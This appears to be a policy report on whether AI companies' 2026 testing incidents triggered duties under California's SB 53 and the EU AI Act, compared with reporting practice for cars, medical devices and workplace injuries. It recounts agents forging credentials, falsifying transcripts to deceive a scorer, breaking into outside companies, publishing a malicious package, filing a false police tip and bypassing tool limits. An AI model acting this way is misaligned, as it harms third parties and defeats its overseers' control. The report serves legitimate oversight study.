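OpenAI was running a test that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, and it had switched off the safety filters that normally block such behaviour. Arnold and Llerena argue that the test was meant to bring out hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled environment, so the exception would not cover deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI's account supports their argument. The company says it wanted to see whether a model could exploit a flaw itself, and that the agents looked for ways to cheat instead.

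The exception should not apply to falsifying a transcript, because ExploitGym does not measure that skill. OpenAI could argue that the exception does cover forging credentials, since this is an ordinary hacking technique and a hacking test is designed to elicit it. However, the agents' task was to attack an assigned target, and these agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

Each kind of deception therefore has a weakness as grounds for a report. The forged credentials plainly defeated OpenAI's controls, but forging them resembles what the test was for. The false transcripts were unrelated to the test's purpose, but they were meant to deceive a scorer.

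The exception would not cover the events of May, which took place during training, but there is less evidence of deception in those events. The agents who exchanged notes that month did so with credentials OpenAI had given them.

### What the break-in demonstrated about catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena give another reason, besides the limited harm, to doubt that the break-in demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. They argue that the ability to hack without human direction makes a model's actions potentially more harmful, but that most improvements in AI do too.

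OpenAI's statements are the best evidence on the other side. In July it wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". In August it called the event the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". If an event "demonstrates" increased risk by showing that the danger was greater than people had believed, OpenAI came close to conceding that this one did.

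SB 53 addresses the risk from a developer's own models, and the break-in is direct evidence about OpenAI's own agents. The break-in would still be relevant if OpenAI answered that it was mostly warning about criminals and other outsiders who might build similar systems.

OpenAI also says that the main model was a research prototype that it never intended to release and has since stopped using. The company's follow-up tests suggest that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring about the public products but less relevant to SB 53, because the failure happened in internal testing without those protections, and the law also covers risks from developing models and using them internally.

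The Act's wording creates another problem because the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. The state could accept that the break-in showed greater danger but say that a few small tests of falsified transcripts did not. This argument works only if the break-in and the deception were separate, and METR's account of the agents' motives suggests they were not.

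Based on the August evidence, the agents probably used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and the exception probably does not cover the false transcripts. A careful assessor could agree or disagree with the state about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would have had much less time to decide. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August. METR's researchers did not finish their first visit until 31 July, and they returned twice in August because the first sets of data were incomplete. The company would have needed the results of an investigation to know whether it had to report the event, which is the circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticise.

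### Whether a European duty applied

The EU's reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models was already in force, but it probably did not cover the break-in. The EU definition requires one of the listed harms. Nobody died, and neither company described any disruption to critical infrastructure. The most plausible harm is a breach of fundamental rights obligations, which include data protection. That would depend on whether the datasets and credentials the agents took exposed personal information, and whose information it was. Serious harm to property is another possibility, but stolen code and a few days of repairs may not be enough to qualify.

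The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI could rely on that exemption for the research prototype, which did most of the damage. The exemption would be harder to claim for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although the agents used a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI would have to argue that testing a commercial model still counted as research before release.

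Herbosch thinks the incident was reportable under the Act. If so, the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed would have required a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the five days are counted from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Those authorities could include the EU's AI Office, but the statement does not name it, and OpenAI's technical report does not mention notifying any government. Uuk reported that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI about safety incidents, but it could have done so with or without a notification. OpenAI could also have filed a report in California as a precaution without the public finding out, because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records.

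### How OpenAI's descriptions changed

OpenAI described the event in several ways over four months. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the most recent description, a statement by company spokesperson Drew Pusateri.

| Date | OpenAI's description | Effect on the duty to report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | A "security incident during model evaluation" and an "unprecedented cyber incident" | "Evaluation" brings the exception to mind, but the exception depends on what the test was designed to elicit |
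| 29 July | "Model behavior observed during the incident" | None, because the Act covers only particular kinds of behaviour |
| 26 August | "Misaligned behavior" and "reward hacking" | None, because neither term appears in the definition and the same report describes attempts to deceive |
| 16 November | "Misaligned model activity" | None |

The first headline could have described a stolen password, but the early account already said that the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. OpenAI's language became more serious over time, and by August the company was saying that its models had acted against its intentions.

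"Reward hacking" is the label most likely to make the event sound routine, and OpenAI calls it a common and long-standing problem across the industry. A company that wanted to avoid the deception category could have used only that term, but OpenAI also described how its models had tried to trick the evaluator. Those facts matter more to a lawyer than any label, and they are the main reason the event looks closer to reportable now than it did in July.

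OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the agents' messages to each other. SB 53's definition requires the risk to be foreseeable, so in a dispute OpenAI could cite the word "unexpected" to argue that this one was not. OpenAI has not publicly used the phrase that way, and the warnings in May and June would make the argument difficult.

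### A coverage gap with one borderline question

The case mostly shows a coverage gap. OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked another company, but the loss-of-control category requires an injury, so the incident fell outside it however it was described. The laws in New York and Illinois would have given the same result if they had been in force.

The event is a borderline case for the deception category, and the public evidence does not show reclassification. OpenAI published the facts most damaging to it, and the state also thought the event was below the threshold. Internal documents would be evidence of reclassification if they showed that OpenAI's lawyers had concluded the event was reportable and then chosen words to avoid reporting it.

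The way staff handled the earlier warnings is a better example of mild labelling. In late June and early July, they treated signs of misbehaving agents as a network alert and then as a compromised server. Both descriptions were accurate, much like the "monitoring outage" ticket in the silent monitor example. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is writing rules for when staff must escalate signs of misalignment. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the early labels with SB 53 in mind. As a result of the mild labelling, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and four days later its agents got into Hugging Face.

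State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Governor Gavin Newsom should have chosen his original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before signing the narrower SB 53.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California pursued OpenAI under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

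The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Neither of the cited laws requires Attorney General Bonta to prove that a model deceived its developer or that anyone was injured. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight.

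The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which contradicts OpenAI's account of an unexpected combination of events. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The difference between those two figures does not prove reclassification. "Lost control" may be the state's phrase, and most of the incidents may have been minor or outside SB 53's definition. An outsider would need the details of each incident to find out. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and mostly sent public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The court has not decided who is right, but the figure of more than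 80 came from an investigation the state opened after a public break-in.

The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to how the company operates. Either could cost OpenAI more than the fines.

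A developer deciding whether to disclose a failure could draw opposite lessons from the lawsuit. OpenAI faces serious legal costs over an event the state did not consider reportable, so staying outside the definition offers limited protection once the public knows about a failure. But OpenAI also published detailed reports and let in outside investigators, and the state sued it anyway. Pusateri complained that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

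While writing their report, METR's researchers similarly worried that they might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

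## How developers labelled similar failures in 2026

Less than two months after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their own models had entered outside companies' systems during hacking tests. All three had used tests from one firm, Irregular, and the explanation for each case included a mistake that left the tests connected to the internet. Google said its model's behaviour was not misalignment. Anthropic first took a similar position but later changed it.

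### Three companies and one testing partner

Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching old test transcripts for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three among 141,006 test runs. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but in fact it did.

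The three models did different things with that access:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

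Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

On 5 August, before Meta had disclosed the case, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and altered its internal systems. According to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed a breach the same day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", which leaves unclear whether the model had changed anything. Irregular said the case did not involve a "sandbox escape". According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating.

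Google's incidents happened in May, before any of the others became public. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. That changed on 18 September, when Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, says Google was confirming details that The Wall Street Journal had already reported.

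In one run, Gemini tried passwords until one worked. In two others, it found login details in public code repositories. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that this was not misalignment.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
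|---|---|---|---|
| **Who found it** | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's announcement; it found a fourth incident in August | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Delay before disclosure** | At least three months after the earliest of the first three incidents, but six days after finding them; over seven months for the fourth | Unknown, because Meta gave no date for the event | About four months |
| **Cause named** | July: mainly misconfiguration. September: misconfiguration and model behaviour | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular's error; Google ruled out misalignment |
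| **Statement about a legal duty to report** | None in the July account | None in the statements quoted by the press | None in the statements quoted by the press |

Google may have had a better case than Anthropic for the milder label, because Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Irregular said that its fictional company's name had overlapped with a real internet domain, much as in the Opus 4.7 incident. Gemini's stopping doesn't prove the milder label was right, though. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic later reran it from points in the same transcript.

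### Why Anthropic changed its label

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The main evidence was that Claude had kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. By 31 August, according to TechSpot, the company blamed a "failure of operational security" but also conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

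In a full alignment assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic still named the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but judged the behaviour misaligned and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The assessment identifies two faults: biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could do harm).

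The case against Mythos 5 rests mostly on experiments with its transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the evidence was real about 1% of the time.

They also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, after adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. This is the strongest evidence against the July label. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

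Other results were more reassuring. When the output included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next move, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's turns came in between.

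Anthropic admits that AI graders did much of the scoring and that edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions. However, its conclusion has some outside support. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its own tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, according to ABC News, so a misconfiguration could not explain these actions.

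In its assessment, Anthropic withdrew a milder label it had already published, even though the misconfiguration was real. This counts against the simplest prediction about incentives, that companies will always choose the milder label. The company also disclosed that it had trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting boundaries but released a version without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

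### Which label a deadline would have captured

The change came too late to have affected a report under California's 15-day deadline. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, so any report would have been due by 8 August, but the September assessment appeared 47 days after the discovery. If a reporting duty had depended on whether the failure was misalignment, Anthropic could have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report, and SB 53 would not have required it to revisit that decision.

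Anthropic's account of the harm also grew more serious. In July, the company said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Because the EU's definition depends on harm, the download and deletions could matter more under it than the word "misaligned".

SB 53 probably didn't cover the incidents under either label. Anthropic reported no injuries and no catastrophic damage. That leaves only the deception category, but Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions or evade oversight.

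Anthropic later ran the Mythos 5 transcript past a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. If "deceptive techniques" covers anything that misleads an overseer, reasoning that makes a monitor less likely to raise an alarm might qualify. But Anthropic ran this check after the event, so the model had not subverted that monitor at the time, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. The incidents therefore look like another coverage gap.

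### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
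- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and rated the cases as much less severe than the break-ins.

The best-known case began on 18 July, in a test that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

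The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was actually 81 days, counted from the tip to the notification.

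Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. That fits the link-shortening cases but not the false tip, where nothing was blocking the model and it made up a witness statement. "Submitting a sensitive form" is also a mild heading for that, although Anthropic published the model's words so readers could judge for themselves.

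None of this had much bearing on SB 53. The model deceived the police, not its developer, and injured nobody, so the tip falls outside the definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The link-shortening cases come closer to meeting the definition. A shortened link hides its destination, so using one to get around a developer's limits is arguably a deceptive technique against a control. But it is hard to argue that these cases demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

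### What the published cases can show

These cases are a poor sample of how companies label their failures, because they include only what a company chose to publish or could no longer hide. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents in response to press reports, and even Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's announcement. A company that found a similar break-in and kept it quiet would not appear in the table.

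The companies also differed in how thoroughly they searched for incidents, or at least in how much searching they described. A developer that searches less finds fewer incidents to label. After its first search missed the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Timing explains some of the difference in labels as well. All three companies first pointed to the misconfiguration. Anthropic changed its label only after weeks of experiments, while Meta answered within a day, so the difference between them may reflect how much each had investigated more than how candid each was. That explanation is weaker for Google if it learned about its incidents in May.

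Anthropic risked little under the reporting laws by calling its model misaligned, since that label does not make an event reportable under SB 53. The company could still lose customers or face lawsuits, but it also had reasons to be candid. It had signed an agreement giving METR access to the transcripts and to employees, so outsiders might soon have contradicted a milder account. It also cited the incidents to support its view that companies should pace AI development. Anthropic softened the harsh label for customers by saying that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use.

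The September assessment shows that companies don't always choose the milder label, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the harsher label triggered a legal duty. Google's and Meta's milder labels are equally weak evidence of reclassification. On the public facts, neither company's incident fell under SB 53, so neither needed the word "misconfiguration" to stay outside the law.

### How many reports developers have filed

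The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, and may not find out before California's first summary, due in January 2027. The EU AI Act sets no date for a similar count of reports about general-purpose models, and none appears to be public.

Anthropic said it had told the White House and the affected agencies, among others, and Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. Either could, like OpenAI, also have filed a confidential report, but their public statements don't show whether they did.

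OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have between them acknowledged at least nine break-ins during 2026, but none of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone, so even a count of zero reported incidents would not prove concealment.

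## Evidence of reclassification in cars, medical devices and workplaces

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to show whether reporting definitions push companies towards milder labels. But carmakers, medical device makers and other employers have decided for decades whether their own failures belong in a category that a regulator acts on, and outsiders have sometimes compared those decisions with the facts. They have found many failures in the wrong category, or in none, but much less evidence that the errors were deliberate.

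### General Motors and the stalling Cobalt

A carmaker in the United States must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and must recall the cars. It does not have to do either for a fault that only annoys drivers. As with AI, the company is the first to judge which kind of fault it has.

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting some small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that slipped too easily out of the "run" position. When it slipped, the engine cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM knew about the stalls by 2004, when a Cobalt stalled on its test track after the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). But the engineers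 did not realise that the airbags stopped working when the engine cut out. Valukas (2014), a former federal prosecutor whom GM commissioned to investigate, concluded in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that staff therefore saw the switch as a "customer convenience" issue (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

That category delayed the recall because it determined who handled the fault and how they assessed it. When GM opened its first internal report on the Cobalt's stalling, staff marked it as a non-safety issue. They reasoned that a driver whose engine had died could still steer to the side of the road, according to an extract from the investigation published by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. The fault then went to committees that consider changes to cars already in production. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that these committees debated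 whether each possible fix was cost-effective. GM would have had to recall the cars for a safety defect, whether or not a fix was cost-effective. Valukas notes that one committee included engineers from across the car's systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one part affected another, but it still did not connect the switch with the airbags.

In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin that advised drivers with the problem to take extra items off their keychains. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger ignition switch for new cars but kept the old part number, which later made it hard for investigators to see why only the older cars kept failing. GM did not start the recall until February 2014. That year it counted more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths caused by the switch. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum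 the law then allowed, for reporting the defect late.

Much of this looks like honest error. The Cobalt's quality manager experienced a moving stall himself and still classified the fault as a convenience issue, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. According to GM's summary, reported in DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, Valukas found no conspiracy and no decision to trade safety for cost.

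The wording of the bulletin is harder to excuse. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that an early draft said the cars could "stall", but the version sent to dealers and NHTSA did not. An employee told the investigators that GM generally kept "stall" out of bulletins because it was a "hot" word that raised safety concerns and suggested that GM should recall the car (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2014). Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* argues that GM knew stalling was a safety defect, since it had lost a court case in the 1970s over loss of power on the road. The group also counts more than 300 safety recalls for stalling.

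The engineers probably believed the "convenience" label, but whoever removed "stall" from the bulletin probably knew what effect the word would have. A neutral assessor who knew the case law would have called the fault a safety defect from the start, so this was reclassification even if most of the people involved were sincere.

AI developers could easily miscategorize failures as GM did. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they treated the early signs of misbehaving agents as network and server problems. However, GM's fault was in a physical part, and engineers could measure how easily the switch turned. Millions of cars had the same switch, so complaints kept arriving until somebody compared the old switch with the new one. An AI developer may see a failure once, in a model that it replaces two months later, and nobody can measure a model's intentions the way engineers can measure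 a switch. A wrong label could therefore last longer in AI, or at least be harder to disprove.

### Deaths in the wrong category

Medical device makers have to choose between categories far more often. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) source *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a manufacturer must report to the agency when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The manufacturer files each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and the FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database.

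A company that picks the milder category, malfunction, must still file a report, but fewer people may read it. According to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, FDA staff read every death report but not most of the others. The FDA says it reviews all reports.

Lalani and colleagues (2021) checked the categories against the text of the reports in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*. They used software to search reports filed between the end of 1991 and April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The search identified 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death, of which 151,145 (52.1%) were in the death category. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports from the other categories.

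In 23% of those 1,000 reports (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%), the reporter had written in the text that the patient died. Across the whole set, that would be about 31,552 deaths filed as something else. Adding them to the reports filed as deaths brings the total to about 182,700, so roughly 17% of all the deaths were in the wrong category. The 17% is the better measure of how often deaths are misfiled, because the 23% covers only reports that were not filed as deaths.

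The FDA disputes what these figures mean. *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report can mention a death without belonging in the death category, which requires the reporter to believe that the device was or may have been a factor. For example, if a man with a working heart pump dies of cancer, a report about the pump's faulty alarm is correctly filed as a malfunction. Lalani and colleagues answer that a death of unknown cause must go in the death category. Both points are right, so 17% is probably too high an estimate of misfiled deaths, but the abstract alone does not show by how much. One of the study's authors, who runs the company that made the search software, accepts that a mislabelled report does not always mean the device was to blame, according to MedTech Dive.

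Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, which the study identifies as a possible conflict of interest. But the misfiled reports are odd evidence of concealment, because the manufacturers wrote in the same reports that the patient died, and a company determined to hide a death would probably have left it out. Staff may have classified what happened to the device rather than to the patient, so that a pump that stopped became a "malfunction" even when somebody died. A company might also have misclassified deaths deliberately, expecting nobody to read the text. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

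Manufacturers also misclassify reports in ways that don't benefit them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about devices that use AI and found 91% in the malfunction category and two (0.21%) in the death category. One maker of blood glucose monitors filed both death reports and stated in each that the death was unrelated to the device. Under the FDA's rule, the company should not have filed them as deaths. The study concludes that the three categories poorly fit the problems AI devices have in practice.

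The FDA responded to Lalani and colleagues by asking for the reports they believed were misclassified, so that it could check them. Its ability to correct any errors may be limited because, according to MassDevice, the agency cannot change a report's category itself and has to send the report back to the manufacturer.

Death is about as clear as a category can be, so if people misfile about one death in six, or even one in twelve, they will probably do worse with "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased catastrophic risk". But researchers could not repeat this study on SB 53 reports. They caught the misfiled deaths because every category had to be reported and each report included a free-text account of the event. An AI developer that chooses the milder label in California usually files nothing, so there is no text to compare with the label.

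### Late reports from device makers

A manufacturer can also weaken the reporting system by filing late. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it. A March 2025 study in *The BMJ* compared the date manufacturers said they learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results for 4,432,548 reports received between September 2019 and December 2022.

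| Category | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The announcement's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline is misleading because it combines about 600,000 reports known to be late with 685,094 whose dates were missing or invalid, some of which may have been on time. Of the reports with valid dates, about 16% were late.

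Manufacturers filed reports of deaths late less often than reports of malfunctions, which suggests that an event's category affects how urgently they treat it as well as how closely the FDA reads the report. A death filed as a malfunction could therefore get less attention from both the manufacturer and the FDA. But manufacturers were late with 22.4% of reports about the riskiest class of device and only 6.9% of those about the least risky, so they were not simply giving priority to whatever mattered most.

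The study could not establish why reports were late. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025), the researchers suggested that manufacturers may knowingly hold reports back or may spend the time verifying what happened. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests problems at a few companies more than a habit across the industry.

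BD, an infusion pump maker with one of the largest numbers of late reports, told MedTech Dive that it reviewed 2 million service records after an inspection in March 2020. The records dated from 2018, and BD reported the events it found in them. If so, many of its late reports exist only because it reviewed old records. A competitor that never did so would show fewer late reports. The same would be true in AI. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts, and a less diligent developer would have had nothing to report.

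Neither study can count events that manufacturers never reported, but an example from Lalani and colleagues, reported by MedTech Dive, suggests the number could be large. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems with the contraceptive implant Essure to its manufacturer, while the FDA received 1,023 reports, or about one for every 31 women who complained. Not every complaint would have been serious enough to require a report. An AI developer's internal tickets could outnumber its official reports by a similar margin, and with so few official reports, nobody outside the company would notice.

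### First aid and recordable injuries at work

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of work injuries. An injury belongs in the log if, for instance, it leads to death, days off, lighter duties or medical treatment "beyond first aid". OSHA lists the treatments that count as first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid, but if a nurse stitches it, the employer normally has to record the injury. A painkiller counts as first aid at over-the-counter strength but as medical treatment at prescription strength.

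The list is exact enough that two people reading the same medical notes should nearly always agree on whether an injury must be recorded. But it makes recording depend on how the injury is treated, which the employer can influence. If a worker has a cut that needs stitches, a supervisor can take them to a clinic and ask for strips instead, and the log will still be accurate.

For *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third had faced pressure from employers or workers to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. Workers may ask for this because they fear dismissal or would lose a bonus that depends on a clean record. The survey is the most direct evidence in any of these industries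 that people deliberately try to stay below a reporting threshold, but it did not measure how many injuries went unrecorded as a result.

Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the cases that Michigan employers reported to the national injury survey, which relies on employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims and other state records for 1999 to 2001. The survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses. The researchers then used the overlap between the sources to estimate how many cases were missing from all of them, which raised the figure to as much as 68%.

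The gap is far too large for first aid alone to explain. Some workers never tell their employer about an injury, some illnesses appear years after the exposure that caused them, and some employers misunderstand the rules. An injury can be recordable but not qualify for compensation, or the reverse, so an employer who assumes the two tests are the same will record some injuries wrongly and omit others. The Michigan comparison is strong evidence that employers' logs are incomplete, but it measures all these causes together, so it is weak evidence about motive.

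The Government Accountability Office found that OSHA's audits could miss unrecorded injuries because inspectors did not always interview workers, and it recommended that they do so. In 2016 OSHA adopted a rule that explicitly bars employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries.

No AI law has a reporting trigger quite like the first-aid rule, but a developer's response to a failure can affect whether it meets the definition. A company that never investigates the silent monitor will have no evidence that the agent acted on purpose, just as an injury treated without stitches stays out of the log. Independent evidence is harder to find for AI failures than for workplace injuries. An injury can leave evidence on the worker's body, in medical records and perhaps in a compensation claim, all outside the employer's control. When a failure inside an AI company harms nobody, the company's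 logs may be the only record.

### The 30-second rule for automated driving

Regulators wrote the rules for automated cars with much more attention to who gets to decide. Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving two types of system. Driver assistance (Level 2), such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions.

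The obvious way to reclassify such a crash as something milder is to say that the human was driving. This may even be true at the moment of impact, because automated systems often return control to the driver when they can't handle a situation. In 2022, NHTSA examined a set of crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency and road maintenance vehicles. It found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than one second before impact. A rule that counted only crashes in which the system was still running at impact would have missed crashes like these.

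NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) instead bases reporting on whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A car at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a system that switches off just before impact does not exempt its manufacturer from reporting. The order has defined "engaged" since 2023 (Ballard Spahr, 2023), and the current wording covers even an attempt to switch the system on that the car rejected.

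NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds by the time it takes to hand over control and by "mode confusion", when drivers are unsure whether they or the car is driving. NHTSA doesn't give preventing evasion as the reason for the rule, but the rule still removes the incentive to evade.

Two other definitions in the order also leave companies little to argue about. A "crash" is any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death, and NHTSA says it chose this wording partly to limit subjective judgement. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, even a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or untruthful reports, so the fine for a single violation could exceed the $1 million maximum under California's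 SB 53 after 36 days.

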